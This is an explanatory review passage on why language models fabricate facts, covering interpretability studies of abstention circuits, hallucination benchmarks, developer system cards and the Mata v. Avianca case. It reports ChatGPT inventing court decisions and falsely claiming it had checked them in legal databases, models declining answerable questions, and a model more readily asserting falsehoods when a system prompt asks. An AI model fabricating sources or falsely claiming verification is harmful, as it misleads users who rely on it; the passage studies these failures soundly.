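In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used circuit tracing, which maps how features influence one another as the model produces a reply. The researchers, quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, say the model has default circuits that make it decline to answer. A question about a familiar subject activates other features, which inhibit these circuits.

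The researchers tested this with a made-up person, Michael Batkin. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports that Claude at first declined to answer a question about him, but began to hallucinate when the researchers injected signals that suggested familiarity. The prompt still contained the same invented name, so the injected signals must have caused the change.

This account predicts that a model will be especially prone to fabricating when it has seen a real name but knows little about it. Suppose a user asks which club a minor goalkeeper joined in 1994. The model has encountered his name in a few match reports but has learned nothing about his career. When it processes the name, the features for known names become active and inhibit the circuits for declining. The model then begins a normal answer, which requires the name of a club. No club is much more probable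 than the others, so it names one that a goalkeeper of that period could plausibly have joined. If the name had never appeared in training, the circuits for declining would have stayed active and the model would have declined.

The error in this example comes from treating familiarity with a name as knowledge of the answer. The name is just as familiar in a new conversation, but a check may still reject the particular club, as with the unknown birthdays.

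Declining by default can't be universal, since the models in the coding study almost never flagged invented npm packages. That study did not include Claude, and Anthropic's result concerns only one version of Claude. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment because the model's weights are not public. Base models are trained only to continue documents, which gives them no default of declining either. Post-training probably creates the default and connects it to a familiarity signal that already exists. Ferrando's results support the idea that the signal already exists, since features from the base model controlled abstention in the chat model.

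### Degrees of familiarity

Both accounts treat a name as either known or unknown. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested whether the signal varies by degree. The study used 240 invented names and the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, writers, musicians and cities, which Brzezinka divided into ten levels of popularity by Wikipedia page views. Twelve models from four families processed a one-sentence question about each name, and a probe estimated from the last token of the prompt whether the name was real.

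In the largest model of each family, the probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93. A classifier that used only the letters in the names reached 0.79, so spelling probably accounts for some but not all of the signal.

The probe's score also rose with popularity in some models. The rank correlation (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation) was 0.57 for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, but only about 0.1 for Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, which have no special focus on Polish. Extra training on Polish text raised the correlation from 0.19 to 0.36 in a Llama model and from 0.10 to 0.28 in a Mistral model. These comparisons are convincing because the models' design and size stayed the same. Familiarity seems to reflect what was in a model's training data, and larger models don't necessarily distinguish degrees of familiarity more finely.

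The language of the question made little difference. When Brzezinka trained a probe on Polish questions and used it on English questions about the same names, or vice versa, the probe kept at least 96% of its AUROC. With names it had not seen, it kept at least 98% for Bielik but only 74–93% for Gemma. In Bielik, at least, the signal seems to depend much more on the name than on the wording around it. If that holds for other changes of wording, a model that fabricates under one prompt and abstains under another may have the same familiarity signal both times but use it differently.

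Some models don't seem to use it. The largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models never abstained in 1,600 answers each, a quarter of them about invented names. Only Gemma-4-12B abstained, on 44% of its answers about real names and 62% of those about invented ones. It abstained on 52–64% of answers about real people but only 3% of those about real cities. Its developers may have trained it to be especially careful about people's biographies.

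Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B, using the names of 42 well-known athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The steering direction was the difference between the model's average activity on the well-known names and its average activity on the other two groups.

| Athletes | Abstention without steering | Steered towards "familiar" | Steered towards "unfamiliar" |
|---|---|---|---|
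| Well known | 24% | 0% | 100% |
| Real but obscure | 81% | 0% | Not reported |
| Invented | 64% | 0% | Not reported |

When steered towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who never existed. Random changes of the same size produced nonsense and never made it abstain. This control shows that not every large disturbance makes the model decline, but other directions might still do so. Brzezinka also built the direction from the names used in the test and applied it throughout the reply, not just while the model read the question. The experiment therefore shows that the direction can control abstention, but not how much the model's own familiarity signal does so.

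The column without steering doesn't fit the goalkeeper example well. If obscure real names were the most likely to prompt fabrication, the model should have abstained on them less often than on invented ones, but it abstained more often. With 42 names per group, the difference could be chance. The model was not specifically detecting nonexistence, though, because it declined to describe many people who exist.

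None of these studies tested software packages. The name dotenv-vault-lite consists of words that are common in programming, so a model may register it as familiar. Or the model may register it as unfamiliar but have learned to abstain only about unknown people, not unknown packages. A familiarity probe could distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. If the name registers as familiar, the model needs outside information, such as a registry search. If it registers as unfamiliar, developers could train the model to act on that existing signal.

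### Measuring the lean towards an answer

Familiar names are only one reason to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the choice between answering and abstaining more generally. They collected 17 tokens that typically begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They then compared the best of these with the best of all the other tokens, before the model had written anything:

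Δ(*x*) = max<sub>*c*∈*C*</sub> *z<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) − max<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> *z<sub>a</sub>*(*x*)

Here *x* is the prompt, *z* is a logit, *A* is the set of abstaining tokens, *C* is the rest of the vocabulary, and Δ is the commit-abstain margin. If the best answering token has a logit of 12 and the best abstaining token has a logit of 9.5, the margin is 2.5, and at a temperature of 1 the model is about 12 times as likely to choose the answering token. When the margin is negative, the model favours abstaining. The sign of the margin at the first token matched whether the full reply answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

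The study covered ten assistant models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The researchers took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, half answerable and half unanswerable. The percentages and AUROCs below are averages over the ten models, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Why a question has no answer | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable, but leaned towards answering | Answerable, but leaned towards abstaining |
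|---|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | It concerns the future or an unsolved problem | 0.79 | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The passage provided doesn't contain the answer | 0.79 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | One of the documents needed is missing | 0.86 | 10% | 42% |
| Average | | 0.811 | 27% | 29% |

The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance for every model and dataset, with AUROCs from 0.640 to 0.913. The models' activity therefore contains some information about which questions have no answer. Still, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with rates ranging from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B.

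The last column shows that the model declined 29% of the questions it could answer, an error just as common as answering when it shouldn't. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a failure of control, in which the model answers despite internal signs that it shouldn't, but a weak tendency to abstain would not explain why it declined questions it could answer. Much of the trouble seems to be that the margin imperfectly separates the questions the model can answer from those it can't, so strengthening abstention across the board would reduce one error and increase the other.

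The margin also doesn't separate detection from fabrication. A reply beginning "No such package exists" and an invented install command both start with a token from the answering set. In one of the paper's examples, the passage states that many of the Scottish Labour Party's key figures were not returned to parliament, and the question is whose key figures were returned. Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The researchers count this as an unsupported answer, although it corrects the false premise.

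The label on their other example is debatable too. The question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels it unanswerable because it is an open research problem, and Llama 3B answered yes. A doctor might well give the same answer. Two examples are too few to tell how common such labels are, but they make the 27% an uncertain estimate of how often the models would fabricate.

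### Early commitment and late correction

Because each component adds to the residual stream, researchers can split the margin into contributions:

Δ(*x*) = *κ*(*x*) + *v*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *v*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *v<sub>K</sub>*(*x*)

Each *v* is the contribution of one attention head or MLP, and *κ* is the remainder. A positive *v* pushes the model towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining. In the multiple sclerosis example, a single MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27 to a total margin of +7.94.

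To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a dial between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They adjusted the dials to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with pressure to turn every dial up and once with pressure to turn every dial down. Components that made no difference followed the pressure. The researchers labeled components that stayed on despite the downward pressure "commitment-promoting" and those that stayed off despite the upward pressure "abstention-promoting". Together, these form what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

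In all ten models, the components labelled commitment-promoting tended to come earlier. The running total of contributions moved towards answering through about the first 80% of the layers, whether the model went on to wrongly answer an unanswerable question or correctly abstain. It then dropped sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through and then dropped too little. The researchers summarise this as early commitment followed by a correction that is often too weak.

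The timing is informative, but the labels are misleading. The procedure sorts components by whether they help separate answerable from unanswerable questions, not by whether they push the model towards answering or abstaining. A component that contributed nothing on answerable questions and −2 on unanswerable ones would do what an abstention signal should, so the adjustment would keep it on and it would be labelled "commitment-promoting". The paper's appendix gives an example of the reverse, a component labelled "abstention-promoting" that pushes towards answering on both kinds of question, contributing +0.3 on answerable ones and +1.5 on unanswerable ones.

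This may explain an odd result from the ablation experiments. Removing the abstention-promoting components made the models switch from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of the test questions and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%, which fits the components' label. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made the models answer more, with 31.7% switching to an answer and only 3.4% to an abstention. It also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17, compared with 0.069 for removing random components. Both effects make sense if the commitment-promoting components include many of the signals that identify unanswerable questions.

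### Amplifying each group

The researchers also multiplied the output of each group. The table shows error rates averaged over the ten models. The middle column is the share of answerable questions that the models declined to answer, and the last column is the share of unanswerable questions that they answered.

| Multiplier | Wrong abstentions, with commitment-promoting components amplified | Wrong answers, with abstention-promoting components amplified |
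|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 32% | 30% |
| 3 | 21% | 20% |
| 10 | 6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 26% |

At multipliers up to 3, amplifying either the commitment-promoting or the abstention-promoting components had the expected effect, and the two worked about equally well. Each reduced one type of error by about a third but raised the other to about 42%. At higher multipliers, amplifying the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated wrong abstentions, while amplifying the abstention-promoting ones lost most of its effect. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signals are inherently too weak to guarantee abstention.

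Damage to the model could produce the same asymmetry. Multiplying a component's output by 1,000 makes it overwhelm everything else in the residual stream, and the model may then favour a meaningless first token. Such a token would almost always count as an answer, because the abstaining set has only 17 tokens and the answering set has the rest of the vocabulary. Wrong abstentions would then disappear, but wrong answers would remain. The paper compares ablation with random removals but reports no random control for amplification. The results for multipliers up to 3 are therefore better evidence, and they don't show that either group is stronger.

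### Using the signals to decide when to abstain

A signal that has too little effect on the model's reply may still be useful to a developer. Nguyen and colleagues used the contributions of the circuit's components to train a small neural network to predict whether a question was answerable. Decisions about when to abstain were right 81.4% of the time when based on this network, compared with 69.2% when based on the sign of the margin. A similar network trained on randomly chosen components reached about 69%, so the selected components contain more of the relevant information. A simple linear classifier achieved 10.6 points of the network's 12.2-point gain.

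Most of the improvement came from the model answering more questions. Wrong abstentions fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of the answerable questions. The published accuracies imply that wrong answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5% of the unanswerable ones. A developer who adopted this policy would get a more helpful model but prevent only about a sixth of the unsupported answers. A stricter threshold could prevent more of them, but the model would also abstain more often.

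The gain also varied by dataset: 21.6 points on KUQ, 8.0 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7.0 on MuSiQue. KUQ includes questions about the future and unsolved problems, which look different from ordinary factual questions, so a classifier might do well on it partly by recognising the type of question. The average gain was 6.9 points on two datasets the network had not seen in training. Two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, gained 6.3 points on those datasets. The signals therefore carry over to new questions and somewhat larger models, but the gains are smaller than the headline figure.

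The study classifies its questions by whether they have an answer. It excludes answerable questions that a model gets wrong, such as one about a birthday it has never learned, and includes no invented packages.

### Probes and missing images

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) suggests two ways a model may come to describe an image nobody sent. It may guess from the text of the question alone, or it may form something like an internal representation of an image and answer as if it had seen one. If the second happens, removing questions with obvious textual clues from benchmarks and training data wouldn't stop it.

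Researchers tested Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-32B-VL-Instruct on questions about medical scans and academic subjects, with and without the image. If a model's two answers matched and used similar words, the researchers labelled the with-image answer a mirage. If the model replied that it couldn't tell when the image was absent, they labelled the with-image answer genuine. They also reworded each question four times and found pairs in which one wording led to a mirage and the other didn't, even though the image was the same. Light paraphrasing can therefore change whether a model reports that an image is missing.

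With the image present, probes on the residual stream predicted the label for these pairs with 57–75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached 45–67%. The probes did better in each comparison, but sometimes by little more than a percentage point.

A second kind of probe used the difference between the model's activity with and without the image, and reached 71–97%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers based the labels on a comparison of the same two replies, and the recorded activity covers the reply as well as the question. If one reply says there is no image and the other describes one, the model's activity for each should be easy to tell apart.

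The labels are also uncertain, because a model that gives the same answer with and without a scan may have ignored the scan, or may have used it and reached the same answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their result as correlational and the two mechanisms as a hypothesis. Their main evidence for the distinction is that the probes worked best on radiology questions, where the text offers few clues. Researchers could test the hypothesis by looking for a direction that represents an imagined image, removing it, and checking whether the model stops describing images but still guesses from text.

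### A vector for hallucination

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used steering to study broader character traits in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each trait, they gave the models some instructions that encouraged it and others that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activity during the discouraged replies from the average during the encouraged ones. They called the resulting directions persona vectors. Adding the vector for hallucination made the models invent more facts.

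This is causal evidence that one direction can increase fabrication on many topics, which fits the role-play account better than a theory based only on missing facts. But the researchers built the vector from replies to instructions that encouraged making things up, so it may partly represent following such instructions. A user who asks for help with dotenv-vault-lite gives no such instruction. A more direct test would be to measure the vector's activity on ordinary requests about real and invented packages, then remove the vector and check whether the models still invent configuration options.

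## Evidence from realistic conversations and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used a single short request. Someone who uses a chat assistant for work may ask several related questions, expect long answers with sources, and use a product that searches the web. Studies of this kind of use capture more of what goes wrong in practice, but they make it harder to tell why a model fabricated.

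### A test with follow-up questions and sources

*HalluHard*, from February 2026, has 950 opening questions: 250 each about legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. One programming question asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking method. A second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the tested model's first two replies, so each conversation contains three replies. Every legal, research and medical question ends with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

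For those three fields, the researchers used 100 opening questions each and sampled up to five claims from every reply. GPT-5-mini, acting as judge, searched for the cited source and read its full text where it could. It then decided whether the source existed as cited and whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is

hallucinated claims / claims the judge could check

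For code, the judge read whole replies, and the rate is

replies with at least one invented package, version, function or argument / all replies

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
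| Code | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The average combines three percentages of claims with one percentage of replies, so it isn't the probability of any particular event. It also doesn't show where search helped. With search, Opus 4.5's average halved, mainly because its rates for research and medicine fell, while its rate for code rose slightly. GPT-5.2 improved on code but not on law. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* lists both models at about 30% with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2.

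These rates are far higher than those on older tests. On LongFact, which covers well-documented topics, GPT-5 models hallucinate in only about 1% of claims without search. On HalluHard's research questions, GPT-5 with reasoning hallucinated in 87%. Half of these questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the judge is strict. It fails citations with the wrong year, claims that the source only partly supports, and true statements attached to the wrong source. The instruction to cite sources probably raises the rate as well, since commercial models in an earlier audit gave no formal citations when nobody asked for them.

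Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain much of the difference. The judge agreed with two human annotators 88% of the time about whether the source supported a claim, on more than 120 claims from ten replies. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

More reasoning helped some models but not others. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, while Opus 4.5's stayed at about 45% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning versions averaged 77% and 76%.

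### What web search leaves uncorrected

For the research questions, the researchers also published the share of claims whose reference failed. Subtracting that share from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cited a real source but weren't supported by it.

| Model | Reference invented or wrong | Real source, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
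| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |

Search eliminated about four-fifths of the bad references for both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It also halved the number of unsupported claims about real sources for Opus 4.5, but hardly changed it for GPT-5.2. One likely reason such claims remained is that the models could find a paper but couldn't open its PDF, so they had to fill in the contents from the title and abstract or from memory. Opus 4.5 also cited more encyclopedia pages than GPT-5.2, which cited more research papers. Encyclopedia pages are easier to read and summarise correctly, so part of Opus 4.5's advantage may come from its choice of sources.

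The errors that remain when a model can search are harder for a reader to catch. Someone who checked only the references would catch 46% of the claims Opus 4.5 hallucinated without search, but only 24% of those it hallucinated with search. For GPT-5.2, the share falls from 37% to 12%. Similarly, a coding assistant that has confirmed that a package exists may still invent its configuration options.

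Search can help more when the facts are easy to look up. In 2025, OpenAI tested its models on FActScore, which breaks biographies into single facts. The highest hallucination rate was 37.7% without browsing and 5.7% with it, although OpenAI's chart without browsing covers two more models.

### Obscure subjects and invented ones

HalluHard also tests when models abstain, using 350 short questions about art, research papers, geography, history and science. The art and paper questions use the same templates for obscure real works and invented ones. One question asks for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real artwork by Abir Karmakar. Another asks which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which doesn't exist.

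The models abstained more often on the invented works and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title has no consistent trace in the training data, whereas an obscure work has a few. A model that has seen the name a few times has some chance of guessing correctly, and ordinary grading rewards guessing in that case. The benchmark's website calls this situation a "dangerous middle zone".

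This fits the idea that a familiar name can keep a model from abstaining even when it lacks the requested fact. But the researchers measured only the replies, and they don't report checking that the invented titles sounded as plausible as the real ones. If "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sounds made up, the models may have reacted to that.

The result seems to contradict the coding study, in which models fabricated on 94% of the invented npm packages. But the coding study used open-weight models, while HalluHard used mostly commercial ones. The requests also differ, since a question about a painting's dimensions requires a specific fact, while a model can construct a plausible install command from the package name in the request. The short question format may also have helped, because the models abstained much more on these questions than in the long conversations.

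In the conversations about code, some models did worse with less common languages. GPT-5.2 without reasoning invented something in 23% of replies about Python and 44% of replies about Elixir, while Opus 4.5's rate rose only from 20% to 23%.

### False references that return

In the conversations about law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later replies. The researchers think models build on their own earlier mistakes. To test this, they used the research questions and counted how many incorrect references from the first reply reappeared in later replies.

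| Model | Incorrect references in the first reply | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

Models clearly do repeat incorrect references, which resembles the way GPT-4 invented a factorisation to support its first answer. But with Opus 4.5, 96% of the incorrect references never reappeared, so repeated references can't account for much of its later error rate. This count would miss any false statement about a source that was repeated without the reference.

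The questions may explain part of the rise. The model playing the user was told to ask something specific that built on the conversation, and a narrower question about law or medicine often requires more obscure details. In the conversations about code, the rate fell over time. The researchers think this is also because the questions became narrower, since a later question might ask only for a fix to a function already in the conversation. Narrower questions could therefore explain both trends. To separate the effect of the questions from that of earlier false references, an experiment could replace the false references in the first reply with correct ones and then ask the same follow-up question.

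### How abstaining changes a hallucination rate

HalluHard's rate leaves out abstentions, because the judge checks only claims that a model makes. Other tests include them. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Their company, Artificial Analysis, defines the hallucination rate as

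incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

This formula measures how often a model gives a wrong answer among the questions it doesn't get right. The company also reports a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones.

An invented example with 100 questions shows how abstaining affects these figures. Each row after the first shows the original model with one change, and no answer is partly correct.

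| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong among answers given | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 45 | 15 | 75% | 53% | −5 |
| Declines its 35 least certain answers | 35 | 15 | 50 | 23% | 30% | 20 |
| Declines five it had right | 35 | 45 | 20 | 69% | 56% | −10 |
| Learns ten it used to decline | 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% | 47% | 5 |
| Declines everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | None given | 0 |

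The second model is more useful than the original if its users can look up what it declines to answer. The third is only less helpful, yet its hallucination rate also falls because the five lost answers increase the denominator. The fourth has learned ten new facts and makes no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate rises from 75% to 90%.

The current results show the same effect. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. The rest of this table follows from the published figures, apart from rounding differences.

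| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 answers 68% of the questions correctly, but a headline reporting its 69% hallucination rate would suggest that most of its answers are false. Gemini 4 Carbon would still be the better choice for someone who can't check the answers.

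Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three. This means it can't have answered more than about 49% of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or only partly answered about half. In the summer of 2026, Artificial Analysis listed an even lower rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A model that small is very unlikely to have stored more facts than the frontier models, so it probably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer.

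When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models had net scores only slightly above zero. The best net score is now 54, even though the company has since lowered most models' scores by removing questions that had become too easy.

Newer models don't always abstain more. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 when answering factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible might prefer Mythos 5.1, but a user who can't check the answers should probably prefer Mythos 5.

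### What developers report about their own models

System cards, the reports developers publish on a new model's safety and performance, often include hallucination rates, but the denominators vary. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, AIgazine reports OpenAI's figures as errors in 0.8% of claims and at least one major error in 5.8% of replies. The two rates are compatible because a reply contains many claims. If 0.8% of claims were wrong, errors were independent and every error counted toward the reply rate, about 5.8% of replies would contain an error if each made seven or eight claims, and about 15% would if each made twenty. A developer can therefore lower the rate per reply by making replies shorter, without making any claim more reliable.

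CCStartup (2026) lists scores of 89.5% and 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 on tests where higher is better, so the model failed in about 10% and 8% of cases. The article treats these successes as errors when it describes Anthropic's "input hallucination rates" as around 90%. It also reports that Opus 4.7 objected to 77.2% of false premises in a set of prompts that Anthropic chose, leaving nearly a quarter unchallenged.

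OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes its test cases from ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI measures the share of new replies with any error and the share that repeat the flagged error. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both measures. OpenAI warns that the error rates will be much higher than in ordinary use, since the test contains only conversations where a model had already failed.

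This way of choosing cases can also distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each make errors in 5% of conversations, but in different ones. A test built only from the first model's errors would make the second look far more accurate, although their error rates are the same. If Sol's users supplied some of the flagged conversations, the comparison favours Astra for this reason. Users also flag only the errors they notice, so they are more likely to report a wrong date for a famous event than a convincing reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

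In another OpenAI test, which is closer to the missing-image experiments, developers give the model a task that needs a web search, make the search tool unavailable, and check whether the final reply admits this. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol failed to admit it ten times as often as Astra. This test is better evidence of a difference between the models because the developers know that the tool is missing and the results don't depend on what users noticed.

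### Fabricated cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an airline asked a federal court in New York to dismiss a passenger's injury lawsuit because he had filed it too late. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a response. The brief, which a colleague signed, cited several court decisions that didn't exist. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

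According to the judge's opinion, Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it gave a general answer without citing any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law, for specific rulings, and for more cases, ChatGPT invented them each time. The fabrication began when he asked for something ChatGPT may not have had, as also happened when researchers asked models for references.

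Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, and it said yes. When he asked for its source, it said that it had double-checked and that the case was in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases it could not search. It also told him the other cases were real.

Schwartz's check was an ordinary user's version of the self-checks that researchers have tested. It failed, but the case doesn't show why. He asked in the same conversation where ChatGPT had supplied the cases, so the model may have been staying consistent with its earlier replies. But it might have called *Varghese* real even in a new conversation, since the name and citation look like those of a real decision. Nobody ran that comparison at the time, and ChatGPT has changed many times since.

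Similar cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a French legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-fabricated material, most often false citations. It passed 500 cases in late 2025 and has kept growing.

The number is evidence that the problem is widespread, but it can't be turned into a hallucination rate because nobody knows how many court filings people have prepared with AI. Five hundred cases would be 0.5% of 100,000 filings, or 0.005% of ten million. The count is also incomplete, because a fabricated citation enters the database only if the person who filed it misses it, somebody then notices it, and a court addresses it in a decision. Growth in the database may reflect more use of AI, closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or better reporting to Charlotin, even if models fabricate less often than before.

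### Causes that product records mix together

If a chat assistant invents a court case on Monday and correctly rejects it on Tuesday, the user may have worded the request differently. The company that runs the assistant may also have changed something the user can't see.

One possible explanation is the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company adds to a conversation. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert something false, if the falsehood seems unlikely to do much harm. Instructions can also reduce false statements. OpenAI's products use standard instructions that discourage deception. OpenAI left these out of its test with the missing search tool, so Astra and Sol may both do better in ChatGPT than in the test.

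The assistant may have searched the web on Tuesday but not on Monday. If so, it rejected the case because of a search result, whether or not the model could have done so without searching. A search can also fail without the user noticing, or return a page that repeats an invented citation.

The reply may even have come from another model. *HalluHard* could identify the model behind each answer because the researchers chose it, but companies sometimes route a request to a different one. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how Anthropic's own apps sent flagged prompts for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had replied. Artificial Analysis also tests Fable 5.1 with a fallback model enabled, so another model may have produced some of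 the answers behind Fable 5.1's score.

Updates cause the same difficulty over longer periods, because an old transcript can't show what the current model would do. For the court case on Monday and Tuesday, an investigator would need the full text that each model received, including hidden instructions and search results, and the exact model version and sampling settings. They could then rerun Monday's request and change one thing at a time. Companies can keep such records, but people who report fabrications usually have only the visible conversation.
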